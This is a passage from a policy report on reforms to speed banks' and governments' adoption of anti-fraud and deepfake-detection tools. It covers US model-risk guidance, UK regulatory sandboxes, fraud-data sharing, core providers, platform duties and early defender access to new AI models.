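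But in June 2023, a month before the center opened, Commonwealth Bank began declining some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or holding them for 24 hours, and announced a monthly limit on them. Either the center or these restrictions could have reduced investment scams, and the national totals don't separate their effects. Comparing Australian banks that restricted these payments in 2023 with banks that waited would help, especially if the comparison counted losses by date of payment and included money that customers first moved to another bank.

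## Reforms to speed adoption that lack outcome data

Britain's refund rule gave banks a reason to adopt software faster, but it did not change their procedures for reviewing and buying it. Other reforms try to shorten those procedures or shift part of the work to regulators, vendors, online platforms or AI developers. Nobody has yet measured how these reforms affect fraud losses, so the evidence for them consists mostly of rule texts, speeches and arithmetic.

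### A lighter review of bank models

The most direct attempt to speed adoption concerns model validation, the stage that a bank lobby said could take up to nine months. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2.

Under the Federal Reserve text, a bank decides how closely to review a model based on its "materiality", which combines the model's purpose with how much of the business depends on its output. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and monitor its performance. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year, but the new text lets the timing vary with the model. A bank with an urgent business need can also start using a model before validation is finished, if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely.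 A sudden wave of account openings using deepfakes would seem to count as an urgent business need.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It generally doesn't cover smaller banks unless they rely on many complex models or do unusual business. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that departs from it will not receive "supervisory criticism" for doing so. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) specifies that non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism. Examiners can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

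No one seems to have published an estimate of how many months this saves. If it removed all nine months of validation in the worked example, the attack window would shrink from 18 months to nine. The real saving must be smaller, because banks will still test their important models.

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank lobby, asked for something similar, a risk-based approach to model review. It also asked the agencies to teach their own staff more about AI, to "alleviate ungrounded concerns". By contrast, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator worries that those policies could hinder oversight as AI-enabled risks grow.

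Customers are the most likely to be harmed. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and suggests portfolio size as one measure of exposure. A selfie check that wrongly locks out 300 people a month could therefore look immaterial to a bank with ten million customers, even though it would matter a great deal to the people locked out. A bank in a hurry may overlook this harm, which a careful bank would consider as part of the model's purpose.

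The new definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed logic trees, so it would probably have fallen outside the definition if a bank had used it.

### What the exclusion of generative AI changes

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management practices are supposed to guide its controls on such tools. Many fraud defenses are neither generative nor agentic, so the exclusion does not apply to them. The placements below are inferences from the agencies' definitions.

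| Fraud tool | Likely position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that flags a fifth card payment in one day | Outside, because it is not a model |
| Transaction scoring | Inside |
| Deepfake detector that scores a voice or video | Inside, if the detector itself is not generative |
| Language model that scores messages for signs of a scam | Unclear |
| Language model that summarizes cases for investigators | Outside |
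| Agent that phones customers or holds payments | Outside |

A deepfake detector therefore gets the lighter, scaled review but usually not the exemption. The exemption mainly helps with AI assistants for investigators, which save labor, and agents, which could do the most damage if they went wrong.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presents the exclusion as a correction, complaining in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. But an opinion article in American Banker argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that banks still have to deal with the risks.

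Removing a rule can slow a cautious bank down. Under SR 11-7, a compliance officer could show an examiner a completed validation file. Without an agreed standard, the officer may still ask for that kind of file, plus a legal opinion on whether it is enough.

Examiners have kept asking banks about AI, and by June 2026 their questions were part of routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape,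 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Some state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to agents from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering generative AI and AI agents. There was no public sign of the request by early December.

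The OCC partly filled the gap alone. On November 4 it published a framework for its examiners (OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026), using "super intelligence" as the government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and covers uses that include fraud detection. The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank may classify a tool by the consequences of failure and by how much authority people have given it, whatever its technical sophistication, a distinction that Michigan's experience showed was needed. A simple agent that can start payments may thus be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

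The framework could also ease the problem of constantly retraining detectors, where it applies to them. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model review to how fast a tool changes and how much it relies on a vendor's updates. A bank could therefore check a minor update quickly and reserve a full review for a major one.

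According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks. But the law firm observes that it shows what examiners may consider, so a large bank's lawyers are unlikely to ignore its sixteen components. The exclusion has therefore probably left banks unsure for most of 2026, though those the OCC supervises have probably been somewhat less unsure since November.

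Vendor due diligence comes earlier in the process and may matter more to small banks. Bowman called current guidance on vendors vague and said the Fed was working to simplify it. According to the Federal Reserve text of the speech, she added that guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools. Nobody has published how long vendor reviews take, so nobody can estimate how much time a simpler review would save. A quicker review could also miss a vendor that stores customers' facial data carelessly.

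### Testing under a regulator's eye

The FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, has taken a different approach to banks' uncertainty by helping firms test AI. In its Supercharged Sandbox, firms experiment with AI away from customers, using computing power and data the program provides. In AI Live Testing, firms nearly ready to launch a system try it in the real market with support from the regulator's staff. Both programs could shorten validation and the time banks spend guessing what their supervisor will think.

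The time a live test saves depends on what the bank needs to learn. Suppose a bank opens 100,000 accounts a month, confirms five deepfakes among them, and tries a new detector on a tenth of the applications. In two months, the detector screens about 20,000 genuine applicants. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 200 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate closely. But the bank will confirm only about one deepfake in that time. At that rate, it would take ten years to collect 60, the minimum for a rough estimate of the share of fakes the detector catches.

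Live tests are thus poor at showing that a detector works, though they are good at protecting honest customers from a bad one. To test whether a detector catches fakes, testers could make deepfakes of consenting volunteers with the newest tools and submit them alongside real applications. A regulator could maintain one set of these deepfakes for all the firms in its program, which would cost much less than having each bank make its own. The regulator would have to keep updating the set, and it would never quite match what criminals send.

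Only the firms that take part benefit directly, unless the regulator publishes what they learn. A bank or its vendor may also treat participation as official approval. A regulator that has helped test a product may find it awkward to criticize the bank for using it.

### Michael Barr's proposals on deepfakes

In an April 2025 speech, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Fed Governor Michael Barr said that fraudsters can try many approaches on many people and need only a few successes, while companies develop defenses more slowly because they have to review and test them (Barr, 2025). He proposed making attacks more expensive and defense cheaper.

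Barr recommended that banks use face recognition, voice analysis and behavioral biometrics, which check how a customer types or moves. Software can also examine a recording's metadata for signs of AI. Banks have to put all of these tools through purchasing and review, so the proposal does not by itself shorten the lag. Barr also wanted banks to check more closely who receives large or unusual payments, which many could do with systems they already have.

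The speech mentions an even simpler defense that worked. An attacker called a Ferrari executive and imitated the chief executive's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The fraud failed because the executive asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer. This defense involved no vendor, and the executive could use it as soon as they thought of the question.

Under Barr's plan, regulators would also update their guidance, with lighter rules for small banks, and promote research into tools against deepfakes. They might also use AI to watch for fraud patterns across banks in real time and warn the banks affected. This would shorten response latency more than adoption lag, since a warning about an account is useful even to a bank with old software. But banks would have to send customer data to supervisors continuously, which would create a serious privacy problem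 and an attractive target for thieves.

Barr suggested making attacks riskier and less profitable through heavier penalties for fraud with generative AI, more spending on enforcement, more consistent laws across countries, and stronger powers to freeze assets. The advantage of these measures is that they don't depend on how quickly banks buy software. Penalties look like the weakest measure, because the people who send the messages in scam compounds are often trafficking victims, and their bosses work where American police can't easily reach them. Freezing assets targets cash-out, the stage criminals have had the most trouble automating.

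### Sharing fraud data

Barr also called for banks and officials to share more fraud data, but warned that sharing is "only as good as the data". Pooling data would shorten the wait for test cases. It would also help banks stop fraudulent payments, because a bank that has just identified a mule account could warn other banks before they send money to it.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act already lets registered banks share information about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. But a bank often suspects fraud before it has seen any laundered money, and its lawyers may not want to rely on the protection in those cases. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law lets firms process personal data to prevent fraud, but only as much as they need.

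The loss of privacy depends on what the banks share. The number of an account that has received stolen money reveals fairly little about anyone else. A customer's full payment history contains a great deal of information, most of it unrelated to fraud. Even a sample deepfake can be sensitive, since it may show the face of the person whose identity the criminal stole.

Sharing fraud flags also spreads errors. If ten banks each wrongly flag one honest person in 1,000, a flagged person can normally go to another bank. But if all ten screen the same people, make their errors independently, and refuse anyone whom any of them has flagged, about 1% of honest people will be shut out of all ten. The banks make the same number of mistakes, but each one does far more harm to the victim. A shared list therefore needs entries that expire and a way for people to challenge them, and banks should investigate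 a match before refusing anyone. These precautions take time to build, but without them a sharing system could repeat Michigan's mistake across an entire industry.

### Shared services for small banks

Community banks rarely build their own fraud software. They rent their main ledger, and often their payment and online banking systems, from a company called a core provider. If the provider doesn't offer a modern detector, the bank may have to pay for a custom connection or do without. SR 26-2's focus on banks above $30 billion will not help small banks much, because their delays come less from their own validators than from their core providers.

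Barr wanted regulators to find out how far core providers are building AI into their products. He said the providers need to invest in cyber defense and make it affordable for small banks, and that "We have a very long way to go" (American Banker's *Fed's Barr*). The OCC also asked community banks about their problems with core providers, with comments due by January 27, 2026 (OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers*).

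A provider that connects and tests a detector for 500 banks could spare them most of the integration stage. Validation might also get shorter, since SR 26-2 accepts that outside parties can validate a vendor's product. One thorough outside review could serve many banks, and each would then only have to check that the detector suits its own customers. The Consumer Bankers Association has asked that banks be allowed to share confidential supervisory information with their vendors where necessary. Currently, a bank may struggle to tell its provider exactly what an examiner found wrong.

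Sharing a system also exposes every bank that uses it to the same failures. A fraudster who learns to beat the detector can use the same method at 500 banks, and a faulty update can lock out customers at all of them at once. Repairs also reach every bank at the same time, so how long the banks stay exposed depends on how fast the provider works. Small banks could be better protected than some large ones if the provider fixes a broken check in a week, but all 500 stay open to attack for a year if the fix takes that long. Banks can at least insist on being able to switch off a bad update themselves.

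### Faster buying by governments

A list of government-approved suppliers, or a contract that several states negotiate together, could shorten only the time before a state signs with a supplier. In Michigan, that took about 18 of the 44 months. If it had taken three, the state would still have waited about 29 months for its system.

A government can save time by buying technology in smaller parts. It can add an identity check run by an outside service before replacing its benefits system, as long as the old system can send the service a name and receive a result. The US Labor Department has offered states identity checks through Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, and at post offices. This avoids 53 separate purchases, although each state still has to connect its own software.

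Officials who buy faster may skip a step they need. Competitive tenders guard against favoritism and overpayment, and losing bidders will object if they can no longer challenge a bad award. But Michigan's false accusations came after a purchase the state had not rushed. A state could sensibly shorten its tender and spend some of the time saved testing the software on real cases before officials use it to accuse anyone.

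### Duties on platforms and phone companies

A law that makes a social network remove scam advertisements puts a duty on the company that sees the scam first. This matters for frauds where the bank has no good defense to adopt, but it does not shorten the bank's adoption lag.

Singapore's rules for phone companies are one example of this approach. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that lets the government impose duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms, with fines that can reach tens of millions of Australian dollars. In November 2025, European Union negotiators provisionally agreed on payment rules under which a platform can owe money to a bank that has refunded a victim, if the platform left fraudulent content up after being told about it.

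In Britain, scams that began online accounted for about £184 million of authorized push payment losses in 2025, and scams that began with a call or text for about £161 million. If a duty of this kind stopped a quarter of the online losses, it would save about £46 million a year. That is less than the £73 million fall after the refund rule, but the duty would stop scams earlier, before victims had spent weeks trusting the scammer. Some scammers would find other ways to reach people, so the lasting saving could be smaller.

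Banks support such duties. Platforms can reply that a removed advertisement often reappears from a new account within hours, and that companies running encrypted apps can't read the conversations where most of the persuasion happens. Heavy fines could lead platforms to delete honest small businesses' advertisements, or phone companies to block legitimate texts. The European approach reduces that danger by applying only after a report, but it also gives platforms a reason not to look for fraud themselves. A platform with a slow review team would have its own adoption lag, and outsiders currently know even less about platforms' lags than about banks'.

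### Early access to new AI models

An AI developer can give banks and their security suppliers a new model before releasing it to everyone else. The defenders can then look for weaknesses in their systems, or see what kinds of scam the model could run, before criminals can use it. Unlike the other reforms, this one gives defenders earlier access without changing their procedures.

The head start shrinks as others catch up. A developer can refuse to serve criminals, but this no longer keeps the abilities from them once they can download a similar open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, the gap was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days,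 because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight release. Gaps for earlier releases ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 130 days (DeepSeek-R1). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average at four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap for cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a larger gap on private tests than on public ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private figure may be more accurate.

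| Source | What it measures | Open-weight gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
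| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Most documented defender lags are longer than three months. Validation alone can take up to nine months, HSBC's Hong Kong bank dropped voice login about 15 months after an American senator questioned it, and Britain's smaller firms added payee checks three to four years after the largest banks. If defenders got a model on its planned public release date and the public got it three months later, many banks would still be reviewing the contract when the head start ended.

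Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before release. Defenders' access during that period would lengthen their head start. But once a closed model is open to the public, criminals can use it for anything its safeguards don't catch, including the harmless-looking messages of a romance scam. For scam conversations, the head start therefore ends at public release, whatever open-weight models can do. The open-weight gap protects defenders only against uses that developers can recognize and refuse, such as breaking into a bank's systems.

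In the worked example, each month of the attack window cost $2 million. Suppose public release is at month 0, and defenders get access three months earlier and can start their whole process then.

| Situation | Loss if the bank needs 21 months | Loss if the bank needs 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| No early access | $36 million | $12 million |
| Three months of early access | $30 million | $6 million |
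| The same, and safeguards make fraudsters wait three more months for an open-weight model | $24 million | None |

The same head start removes all of the fast bank's loss but only a third of the slow bank's. Early access therefore helps most at institutions that have already shortened their other delays, and it can't replace shortening them. These figures overstate the benefit of early access, since a bank usually can't start reviewing a detector before its vendor has built it. They may also understate how long fraudsters take, given forum users' complaints about open-weight models.

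Developers can work with only a limited number of partners, and they will probably choose large banks and security companies. If these partners fix their weaknesses first, criminals have more reason to attack credit unions that weren't invited. Each extra partner also adds people who could leak or misuse the model. A bank that rushes to connect a powerful new model to its internal systems could create the kind of opening that Binance's attackers used.

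For deepfakes, the most useful partner may be the company that makes the detector. None of the gaps in the table measures voice cloning or video, so defenders can't assume they have three months, or any time at all. But Richings and colleagues found that detectors do far better on fakes from tools they have been trained on. If the maker of a voice generator gave detector companies a few thousand samples one month before release, those companies could retrain their detectors before the tool came out. A bank would then benefit as soon as it installed the update, though its own review could delay that by another nine months.
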